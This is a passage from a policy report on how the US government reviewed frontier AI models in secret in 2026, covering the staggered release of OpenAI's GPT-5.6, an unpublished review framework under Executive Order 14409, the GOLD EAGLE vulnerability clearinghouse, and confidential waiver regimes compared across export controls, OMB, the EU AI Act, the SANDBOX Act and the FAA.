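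OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline. On 24 June Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios also reported that ONCD and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of government-approved partners. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, a news story by Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, made the request public on 25 June. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

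The government issued no public order, but OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, a blog post named after the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models. The company said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners and had told the government who they were. It objected to the arrangement, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

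About 20 organisations received access at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but that they couldn't share how the White House was approving the names. It isn't clear whether OpenAI knew the criteria and had to keep them private, or never learned them.

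Axios' source said the government made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capabilities. OpenAI's own results partly support this. The company reported that Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing only about a third as much text. But it also reported that Sol had not crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety rules. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't put together a complete working attack by itself. Officials have not said what level of capability triggered the request, so readers can compare these results only with OpenAI's threshold.

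CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. Altman told CNBC that day that the process had been a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said OpenAI had made "many changes" along the way, Fortune (2026) reported, but didn't say what they were. According to PYMNTS's account of the interview, *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government*, the government ran tests and raised problems for the company to fix.

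The review may therefore have made GPT-5.6 safer, but without a list of the changes, outsiders can't tell whether officials caught a serious flaw or asked for minor adjustments. They also can't tell what made the model acceptable on 9 July but not two weeks earlier.

### Whether OpenAI could have refused

The White House denies that it approved anything. When Axios reported on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", an official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official said that any testing or meetings were voluntary, and pointed out that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing.

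There is evidence that OpenAI cooperated voluntarily. No published order bound the company, so launching GPT-5.6 on its own schedule apparently would not have broken any law. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump had not invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. No account of the talks describes an explicit threat. Rozenshtein noted that in mid-June the government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate, and wrote that a limited preview was the strongest path to a wide release within weeks.

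But the events of 12 June gave OpenAI good reason to worry about refusing. Sacks, who defended the administration, said it had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and imposed export controls when the company said no. Thirteen days later, OpenAI received a request about a model that officials considered similar. Lutnick, whose department had issued the directive, was personally involved in the discussions.

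Fable 5 was already in public use and someone had reported a specific jailbreak, whereas GPT-5.6 had not yet launched. Officials might have accepted a refusal from OpenAI, but the company could not reliably predict this because the government had published no criteria for when it would use export controls on a model. If OpenAI had refused and guessed wrong, it could have lost weeks of sales worldwide. Axios concluded that, after the Fable 5 case, AI companies needed to keep the government happy.

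The officials' language was inconsistent too. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's post on X, which said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" was literally accurate for Anthropic, because the export controls stayed in force until the department lifted them. But in the post announcing the end of the controls, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over who else could have Mythos 5, although by then it was apparently free to decide for itself.

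The request to OpenAI was legally voluntary, but the company made its choice under pressure, and secrecy added to that pressure. If BIS had published its conditions for restricting a model, OpenAI could have checked whether GPT-5.6 met them and negotiated accordingly.

### Companies' reluctance to press for clarity

Industry representatives told Politico that they were afraid to press the White House for clarity about the rules, according to The Next Web (2026). They worried that lobbying too hard could bring export controls or other retaliation. One policy adviser who works with major AI developers said it felt as if the companies were "walking on eggshells".

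These sources were anonymous, and the reports do not show that officials punished any company for asking questions. Anthropic and OpenAI also criticised the government publicly while their models were under restriction. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and disputed the evidence for it on the day it arrived, and it had its models back within three weeks. This suggests that the largest developers could complain about the process without severe consequences. A smaller company with fewer lawyers and less contact with the White House might reasonably be more cautious.

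Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department on technology under President Biden, gave Politico a different explanation for the confusion. He said the administration had dismissed the risks for so long that it had neither prepared nor hired experts, and that the result was "opaque, almost vibes-based". Khan is not a neutral observer, but if he is right, what looked like secrecy in June was partly a lack of settled rules to disclose. The review framework was not due until August, and OpenAI said at the time that it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

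Each company had to negotiate without knowing what the other had been told. Axios reported that OpenAI had no access to Anthropic's discussions with the White House, even while its own staff were holding daily technical talks about GPT-5.6. Anthropic's new classifier and promises of early access might have shown OpenAI what officials wanted, but Anthropic did not make them public until 30 June, four days after OpenAI began its limited release.

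## The unpublished US framework for reviewing models before release

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated in June 2026 without a written procedure, although President Trump had already told officials to write one. Executive Order 14409, which he signed ten days before the Anthropic directive, gave agencies until 1 August to design a review process. The White House says it met the deadline, but it has not published the resulting framework. Outsiders have to infer the procedure from the order and from what people at White House meetings told reporters.

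### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 requires officials to develop the classified benchmark and set the threshold for covered frontier models. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, but must consult ONCD, the president's science adviser and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, although one of its units already tests models.

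Under Section 3(b), officials are to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can use the framework to ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners.

In May, Axios reported that a draft of the order would have had companies share models at least 90 days before public release. The final version shortened the period to 30 days, ending when the first selected partners receive the model. Public release may come later.

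Choosing partners is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might get access to covered models. But it never defines a trusted partner, as the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out.

Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer therefore could not sue for a breach of the order itself if officials kept its model for longer than 30 days or refused to tell it whether the model was covered. The developer would need to rely on another law or a signed agreement.

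### One model's path through the review

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and wants to give it to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 March 2027. The table lists each step of the model's review and the source of the information about that step. Most of the leaked details come from Axios, which spoke to several people briefed on the White House meetings of 4 August 2026.

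| Step | Source |
|---|---|
| The company asks officials whether the model is a covered frontier model | The order |
| The NSA's director decides, using the classified threshold | The order |
| The score that puts a model over the threshold | Unknown |
| The company hands over a version close to the one it will release | Leaks |
| Government access starts on 30 January at the earliest | The order |
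| The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it | Leaks |
| Employees have limited access to the model during the review | Leaks |
| Officials from several offices take part in the review | Leaks |
| The tests they run, and the result that would worry them | Unknown |
| The company and the government choose the trusted partners | The order |
| The criteria for choosing them | Unknown |
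| The company releases the model to the partners without needing a licence | The order |
| What officials do if the company releases it despite their objections | Unknown |

A company can't tell on its own whether its model is covered, because the threshold is secret. Latham & Watkins advised developers of models with significant cyber capabilities that they should expect to consult the government to find out. A company therefore has to tell officials about an unreleased model before it knows whether the review applies. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company that submits several models could get a rough idea of where the threshold lies, which a newcomer wouldn't have.

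Because officials prefer nearly finished models, testers see something close to what customers will get, but the company has less time to fix any problem they find. By the time testing starts, the company's own staff may also have been using the model for months.

The reported limit on employees could address that last problem, depending on what it means. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took it to suggest that a company's own staff would have restricted use of their model while officials evaluated it. If so, a developer could lose up to a month of internal work with its best system, which is a lot to give up for a voluntary scheme. But the limit may apply only to the copy that officials are testing. It would then protect the model from theft but do little about internal use.

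The order also calls for rules on how the government may use a model it receives, but nobody has reported what these are. The rules matter because the government wants such models for its own work. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nothing public shows whether the NSA may use a model in its operations while reviewing it.

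### What people briefed on the framework reported

Axios' sources said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In September, a source told Axios that the definition amounted to telling companies they would know when they were making such a model.

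This definition is hard to reconcile with the order, which refers only to cyber capabilities. The framework may extend the review to other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Officials may instead have kept the wording loose because the precise test is in the classified benchmark, which the people who spoke to reporters may never have seen. The framework is also only seven pages long, by ONCD's count, which leaves little room for technical definitions.

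The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and provides that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once they are released. Sources also expected many companies with less advanced closed systems to fall outside it. Excluding open models means the review doesn't cover the Chinese ones that worry many officials. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for those models, and that officials were negotiating limits on their use separately. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, thought the exclusion could still help Chinese open-source companies.

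The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release, such as the July breach of Hugging Face. Section 3 of the order did not call for one either. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to the public.

All of these reports depend partly on memory, because the White House did not let people at the early-August meeting scan or photograph the text. Fortune's reporters heard an account similar to the one Axios published, but possibly from the same people. Some details may also have changed since. In September a White House official told Axios that work with industry to put the framework into practice was continuing, and sources said companies still didn't know how to begin the process or who would review their models.

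### Who has read it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios on 3 August that the administration was talking to "many more" companies. The same official said the administration did not have to broadcast unclassified material. That explained why the White House was able to keep the framework private, but gave no reason for doing so.

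The next day, officials took companies through the text. Nolan named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, added Microsoft and "a variety of smaller companies". Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations. Both accounts can be right if a few small companies attended and most did not. Nvidia, at least, was sympathetic to open-source developers, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, advocates open models. Axios' sources said open models came up, but gave no details.

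Allied governments know little more about the framework than the uninvited companies do. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any of these governments could become trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not reply.

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objected that the public could neither see who was helping to shape the framework nor judge the benchmarks companies had to meet. Reporters have since identified many of the companies, but through sources rather than an official list.

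### How knowing the rules becomes an advantage

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that Congress needed the text while it was drafting its own rules for frontier AI. They also warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies could distort the market and entrench those companies' models.

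In a hypothetical case based on the leaked requirements, two companies finish equally capable closed models in the same week. The first attended the August meeting, so it has already built secure storage, set up access logs and allowed for the 30 days in its launch plan. The second learns of these requirements only when it approaches the government, and needs, say, three weeks to meet them. It therefore reaches its first customers three weeks late, even though its model is no less safe.

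Companies in the review process can also use it to attract customers. A bank choosing between two models may prefer the one that officials have reviewed, even though it can't find out which tests the model faced. Nolan reported that some people in the open-source community are more worried about losing buyers to "government-approved" closed models than pleased to be exempt from review. Companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model for review.

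Axios reported that companies that saw the draft sent back edits. The coalition worried that this could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Officials had good reason to consult developers, since they needed to know what a company could practically hand over. But neither the framework nor the edits are public, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies asked for workable procedures or for rules that would burden their competitors.

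The complaint has limits. A company whose models are well below the frontier faces no review and has little to prepare for. Nolan noted that the exclusions could help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer regulatory obstacles. A developer that thinks its next model may qualify can ask officials under section 3(b). Leaks have also given everyone part of the advantage. No company appears to have shown publicly that it lost a customer or delayed a launch because it hadn't read the framework.

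The complaint is therefore most convincing for a developer of closed models that is just behind the leaders, wasn't invited to the meeting, and might cross the threshold with its next model. It is weaker for most open-source developers, who mainly worry about how customers will interpret a government review.

Other critics objected to combining voluntary participation with hidden terms. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Ropes & Gray had predicted more mildly in June that companies could come to feel they had to comply with the review periods and trusted-partner tier. A source told Axios in August that the framework relies on companies wanting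 to be in the government's "good graces". If that's right, a company may follow the framework to protect its relationship with the government, whatever section 3(c) provides.

Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the framework to bank regulation, where it said outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison supports publishing the standards, but not everything a regulator learns about a particular bank. The White House has offered no detailed public defence of keeping the whole framework private. However, the trade publication Campus Technology suggested in *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that some of the programme's secrecy may be unavoidable.

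### GOLD EAGLE, the vulnerability clearinghouse

The same executive order created GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House announced on 14 July. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) explained that it is separate from the review framework. It deals with the flaws that AI models find rather than the models' release.

AI tools can now find so many software flaws that maintainers struggle to keep up. Without coordination, several organisations may scan the same program and send its maintainers duplicate reports, while nobody checks another program that hospitals depend on. Under section 2(d) of the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, confirms that flaws are real, decides which need fixing first and helps distribute the patches.

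The Treasury Department manages GOLD EAGLE, with help from CISA, the Defense Department, open-source software groups and companies that run critical infrastructure, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026). A senior White House official told reporters that GOLD EAGLE would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws. Outsiders can submit reports through a platform that officials developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

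The White House (2026) said that GOLD EAGLE was already receiving vulnerabilities and ranking them by priority. It did not say how many vulnerabilities the programme had received, how many of them companies had patched, or which open-source groups were participating. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that officials hadn't explained how they would protect sensitive data or how the programme would fit with CISA's existing ones. GOLD EAGLE mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

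A public list of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so GOLD EAGLE has to keep much of its data secret. Collecting that data in one place also makes it a target. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that federal systems holding sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could attract malicious actors. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reported that in November hackers got into some systems at the Treasury's financial crimes unit. The report doesn't connect the breach to GOLD EAGLE, but the Treasury manages that clearinghouse.

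### From September to December 2026

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on growing concern about AI threats. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the companies are to assess risks, let outsiders review their work and monitor their own models' abilities and behaviour. The accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force. Trump has presented it as industry self-regulation.

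The accord concerns how six companies police their own models, while the framework concerns what the government sees before a release. Microsoft, which attended the August briefing, has not signed the accord.

The White House has been more open about the accord's timetable than about the framework. It announced deadlines after a meeting on 3 December, Reuters reported. By the end of the year, each company is to hire its external auditor and announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. Outsiders can check whether some of these deadlines are met, but none of them requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

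On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump did not say what powers it would have, and nobody has announced a role for it in enforcing the accord.

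Clayton's appointment keeps AI oversight close to the intelligence agencies. Representative Lori Trahan had argued in August that it belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". But Clayton's group has instructions to consult more widely than officials did over the framework. Trump said this would include consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, expects oversight to develop through discussion. In an interview described in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, he cited risk models that financial companies developed with their regulators.

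Kirsten Davies, formerly head of cybersecurity at Unilever, replaced Sean Cairncross as National Cyber Director, according to Cybernews. Her office, ONCD, had withheld the framework from Protect Democracy at the end of October, and by early December there was no sign that the White House had published, revised or replaced it.

Clayton's group could reopen some of the questions the framework left unanswered. It has until around the beginning of February 2027, 120 days in all, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. It will also examine the existing ways of reporting AI-related hacks and other incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

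## Waivers and exemptions granted without public notice

Publishing the review framework would not, by itself, show how strictly officials apply it. Officials can grant a waiver, which exempts a particular company, model or use from a rule or loosens the rule for it. The rule still applies to everyone else as before, and its text does not change, so reading it would not reveal the waiver.

### Four kinds of waiver

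A rule can contain its own waiver by excluding a whole category from its scope, as the review framework reportedly does with open models. Such an exclusion stays hidden only while the rule itself is secret, because anyone who can read the rule can see it.

An individual licence or exemption frees one company, or a list of companies, from a rule that still applies to everyone else. For example, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June let selected institutions use Claude Mythos 5 without an export licence. These decisions are usually in a separate document from the rule, so publishing the rule doesn't reveal them.

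A decision not to enforce a rule is harder to detect than a formal waiver. Officials know that a company has broken the rule but do nothing, and they may never record the decision. Outsiders can't tell whether the agency chose not to act, was short of staff, or hadn't noticed the breach.

Officials can also withdraw a restriction without publishing their reasons. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, Fable 5's return was public, but the department does not appear to have published the standard that the models had met. There may not have been one, since Axios reported that government and industry had no shared view of how severe a jailbreak had to be to cause concern. A withdrawal ends a restriction instead of making an exception to it, but the difference is small when the restriction applied to only one company.

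Hidden waivers mislead people about how a rule was applied. For example, a published rule might require developers to fix every known jailbreak before release. Ten models come out in a year, and officials quietly exempt four because the fixes would take too long. Someone who has read the rule assumes that all ten models met the standard, when only six had to. If criminals then use one of the exempt models in an attack, that person may think the rule is too weak and ask for a tougher one, although officials never applied the existing rule to that model. Even the number of waivers can mislead, because the four exempt models might have most of the users.

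The reader could also think oversight is looser than it is. Officials may have granted the four waivers only because the developers agreed to limit their customers or accept extra monitoring, and the reader would not see those conditions either.

### Who can grant a waiver, and who learns of it

Rules on exceptions differ widely. US export licences fall under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, whose confidentiality clause is in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*. In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the terms on which federal agencies can waive safeguards on their own use of AI. Article 46 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*) allows some AI systems onto the market before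 they have completed the required checks. In the US Senate, the SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for relief from federal rules (AGORA, *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*, 2025). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has long granted exemptions from safety rules, is a useful contrast.

| Regime | Who can grant a waiver | How long it lasts | Who learns of it | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
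| US export licence | The Commerce Department, with other agencies | The licensing and confidentiality sections set no term | The applicant; congressional committees that ask | The applicant gets them after a refusal |
| US agencies' AI safeguards (M-25-21) | The agency's chief AI officer | No maximum, but the officer must recertify it every year | OMB within 30 days; the public through a summary | OMB and the public get them |
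| Article 46 of the EU AI Act | A national market surveillance authority | A limited period, while the checks continue | The Commission and other member states | The request must justify itself; no duty to publish |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | The agency behind the rule, or a White House director on appeal | Two years, renewable up to four times | Congress; consumers, if the product reaches them | The agency records them; no general duty to publish |
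| FAA exemption | The FAA | Usually until a stated date | The public | The published decision includes them |

### Confidential export licences

The export law makes secrecy the default. Under § 4820, officials must withhold information they obtain in connection with a licence application, including the application, the licence and the decision. FOIA's Exemption 3 protects these records from disclosure unless the Commerce Secretary determines that releasing them is in the national interest. BIS therefore doesn't have to justify each refusal to publish. Secrecy has ordinary commercial reasons, since an application can show rivals what a company is selling and to whom.

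The licensing rules printed after the U.S. Code's *§ 4814. Administration of export controls* require the department to be open with applicants about how their requests are progressing and why any are refused. Competitors have no such right and may never learn that a rival has applied.

The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can ask for licensing information, and the department must provide it. The committee can't disclose anything a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. A newer version of the licensing section, reproduced by CustomsMobile, adds a report listing the applicant, item, end user, estimated value and decision for each application it covers. That text refers to congressional committees and has its own confidentiality clause, so the report might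 not give the public any names.

Another export control provision, in a statutory note published by GovInfo, requires a report to the Senate Banking Committee on which requirements officials are waiving and why. Congress has therefore required explanations of export control waivers, at least for its own members.

The June letters to Anthropic fit this system awkwardly. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the process for "is informed" letters differs from the licensing process, which supports Rozenshtein's conclusion about what kind of letter the 12 June directive was. Section 4820 covers information "submitted or obtained" in connection with applications and other export control operations. A letter that BIS writes itself is not obviously submitted or obtained, though the section's list of protected records also includes licences and other authorisations.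 Lutnick's permission for selected partners looks more like an authorisation, so the department could argue that the law protects Annex A, the attached list of names. The Secretary could still publish the list if he found that doing so was in the national interest.

The section also does not prevent a company, such as Anthropic or one of its partners, from publicly describing its own licence.

### Published waivers for government AI

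M-25-21 has much stronger disclosure rules, but it covers a different activity. It applies when a federal agency uses AI as a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone keeps a government benefit. The agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it, then monitor it, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal.

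An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system, but cannot delegate the decision. The officer must first find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. OMB receives the justification and supporting evidence. The public gets a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and government-wide policy allow.

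An agency with no active waivers has to say so publicly, which lets outsiders tell an agency that has none from one that hasn't disclosed them. Export licensing has no equivalent requirement, so silence from BIS could mean either.

The memorandum does not cover AI used as part of a national security system, and its safeguards do not apply to intelligence agencies. Small, short pilot programmes are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency has to track these certifications centrally, but the publication requirement mentions only waivers and determinations about which systems count as high-impact. An agency could therefore avoid publishing a waiver, at least for a while, by running the system as a pilot.

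M-25-21 does not cover release decisions about frontier models, because it governs how agencies use AI and not how they regulate companies. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when an agency relies on it to decide export control cases. If BIS used AI this way and waived the testing requirement, it would normally have to publish a summary of the waiver, but the export licences that the system helped to decide would stay confidential.

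### Europe's temporary exception

The AI Act normally requires a high-risk AI system to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Article 46 lets a national authority allow a particular system into use in its own country before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. This is allowed because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 130*, rapid access to new technology may sometimes be crucial for people's health and safety. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the law's substantive requirements.

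Other governments and the Commission have 15 days after notification to object to an authorisation. If nobody objects, the law treats it as justified. If someone does, the Commission consults the company and the country that granted it, and can end the authorisation. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system before requesting authorisation, but if the request is refused, they must stop immediately and discard the results. The notification excludes their sensitive operational data.

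This gives the waiver serious outside review, but only by officials. Article 46 doesn't require anyone to tell the public or the company's competitors. It applies to high-risk systems, such as certain border control tools, and not to frontier models as such. A developer could not use it to avoid the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models.

Officials have little to waive for now. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 46 unchanged but postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay gave companies far more relief than an individual waiver would, but legislators granted it openly and to everyone, explaining that technical standards and national oversight bodies were behind schedule.

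The same regulation may also require the EU AI Office to publish some decisions not to enforce. When the AI Office investigates a system within its powers and finds no grounds for a decision of non-compliance, it must close the case with a formal decision. It must publish the decisions it makes under the same article, naming the parties and giving the main content. This seems to include decisions to close a case, although the AI Office could still decline to open one without telling anybody.

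### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee (*Sen. Cruz*), he said it would give entrepreneurs room to build and compete within safety and accountability limits. A company seeking a waiver would apply to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), who would send the application to every agency whose rules the company wanted waived. Each agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the director, who could approve the waiver anyway. A waiver could last ten years if renewed the maximum four times.

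The law firm Steptoe, in *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI*, described the bill as a government-wide enforcement discretion programme. In effect, the bill would turn decisions not to enforce into written agreements with conditions and end dates. The company would have to report consumer harm within 72 hours, and consumers would keep any existing right to sue for damages.

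An advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* objected that agencies would lose control of their own rules. It said a waiver would follow automatically if an agency missed the 90-day deadline. That slightly overstates the bill, under which the director would presume that the agency had no objection and then "may proceed". The group accurately described the director's power to overrule a refusal. Cruz replied to such concerns that a sandbox was "not a free pass".

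The bill would require more disclosure than export licensing does. A company would have to state on a public website that it was taking part in the program and that its product might expose consumers to certain risks. It would have to post this notice before the product reached consumers and keep it up while the waiver lasted, but a waiver for an internal development method might not require a notice. The bill also doesn't expressly require the notice to name the waived rule. Congress would receive an annual report naming every company with a waiver, and an annual message, printed in the Congressional Record, would list how often agencies had waived each rule.

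Under the bill, if the OSTP director proposed a waiver and an agency granted it, the director would have to publish it in the Federal Register, and any company could then apply to use it. This would solve much of the problem of unequal advantage between competitors. The bill has no such rule for waivers that companies request.

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 2750* lists no later action. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, noted that Cruz chairs that committee, so a hostile chair can't explain the delay. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

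### Public exemptions in aviation

Aviation regulators handle exceptions to safety rules more openly. A company that wants an exemption from an FAA rule files a petition explaining why the exemption would serve the public interest and how it would keep people safe. The FAA normally publishes a summary, invites comments and puts its decision in a public docket. It can skip the comment stage in some cases, such as when it has good reason to act quickly.

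A competitor can read the decision, see which conditions the FAA imposed and ask for similar treatment. The comparison with frontier AI is imperfect because an aircraft exemption rarely reveals anything that would help an attacker, while the evidence behind an AI decision might describe an unfixed jailbreak. This risk is a stronger reason to remove technical details from a published decision than to hide who received an exemption or which rule it changed.

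### Whether secret waivers for frontier models exist

No public evidence shows that officials have granted a waiver for a frontier model and kept it entirely secret. The closest documented case is the permission of 26 June, whose existence became public the same day. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an exemption for "certain trusted partners". Officials have not published the names in Annex A or the criteria for choosing them.

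The wording of that permission also shows how an exemption can strengthen a disputed rule. According to Semafor, Lutnick wrote that a licence would "no longer be required" for the selected partners, which assumes the law had required one. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* pointed out that whether existing law treats access to a model as an export was still debatable. If it doesn't, the partners received permission for something they were already free to do. Once they had the model back, they had little reason to dispute the licence requirement.

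The withdrawal of the controls four days later is documented, but very little of the reasoning behind it has been published. Kessler said the original letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and identified CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. Neither that evaluation nor CAISI's reported praise for Anthropic's safeguards appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence changed between 12 and 30 June or officials weighed it differently.

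OpenAI's wider release of GPT-5.6 in July was not a waiver in the same sense, because no published rule or order had required the company to hold the model back. As long as the review framework remains voluntary, officials could also agree to shorten or skip one company's review without waiving any legal duty. Such an agreement could still favour that company over a rival that went through the full 30 days, and no public document shows whether officials have made one.

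An export licence for a frontier model would be confidential by law, and a decision not to enforce a rule might leave no record, so outsiders would probably see no evidence of waivers even if officials had granted several. The lack of evidence therefore can't prove that companies have received hidden favours or that the White House has treated them all alike.

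## How secrecy changes what officials and companies choose to do

Nobody outside government can count hidden waivers, but economists have long studied how officials behave when few people are watching. Most of this research concerns bribes, patronage and public spending, and none of the studies below is about AI. They give reasons to expect certain kinds of behaviour from officials who decide in private, but they are not evidence that anyone who reviews frontier models has taken a favour.

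### Why a hidden gain costs more than the sum taken

Bribes and taxes both take money from people who need something from the government, but Shleifer and Vishny (1993) argued in *Corruption* that bribes do much more economic damage, partly because they have to stay secret. They assumed an official who controls something other people need, such as a licence or a contract, and wants to profit from it without getting caught. A government can tax almost any activity openly, but this official can collect only where the money is hard to trace. He therefore favours activities that hide bribes well, whether or not the public needs them.

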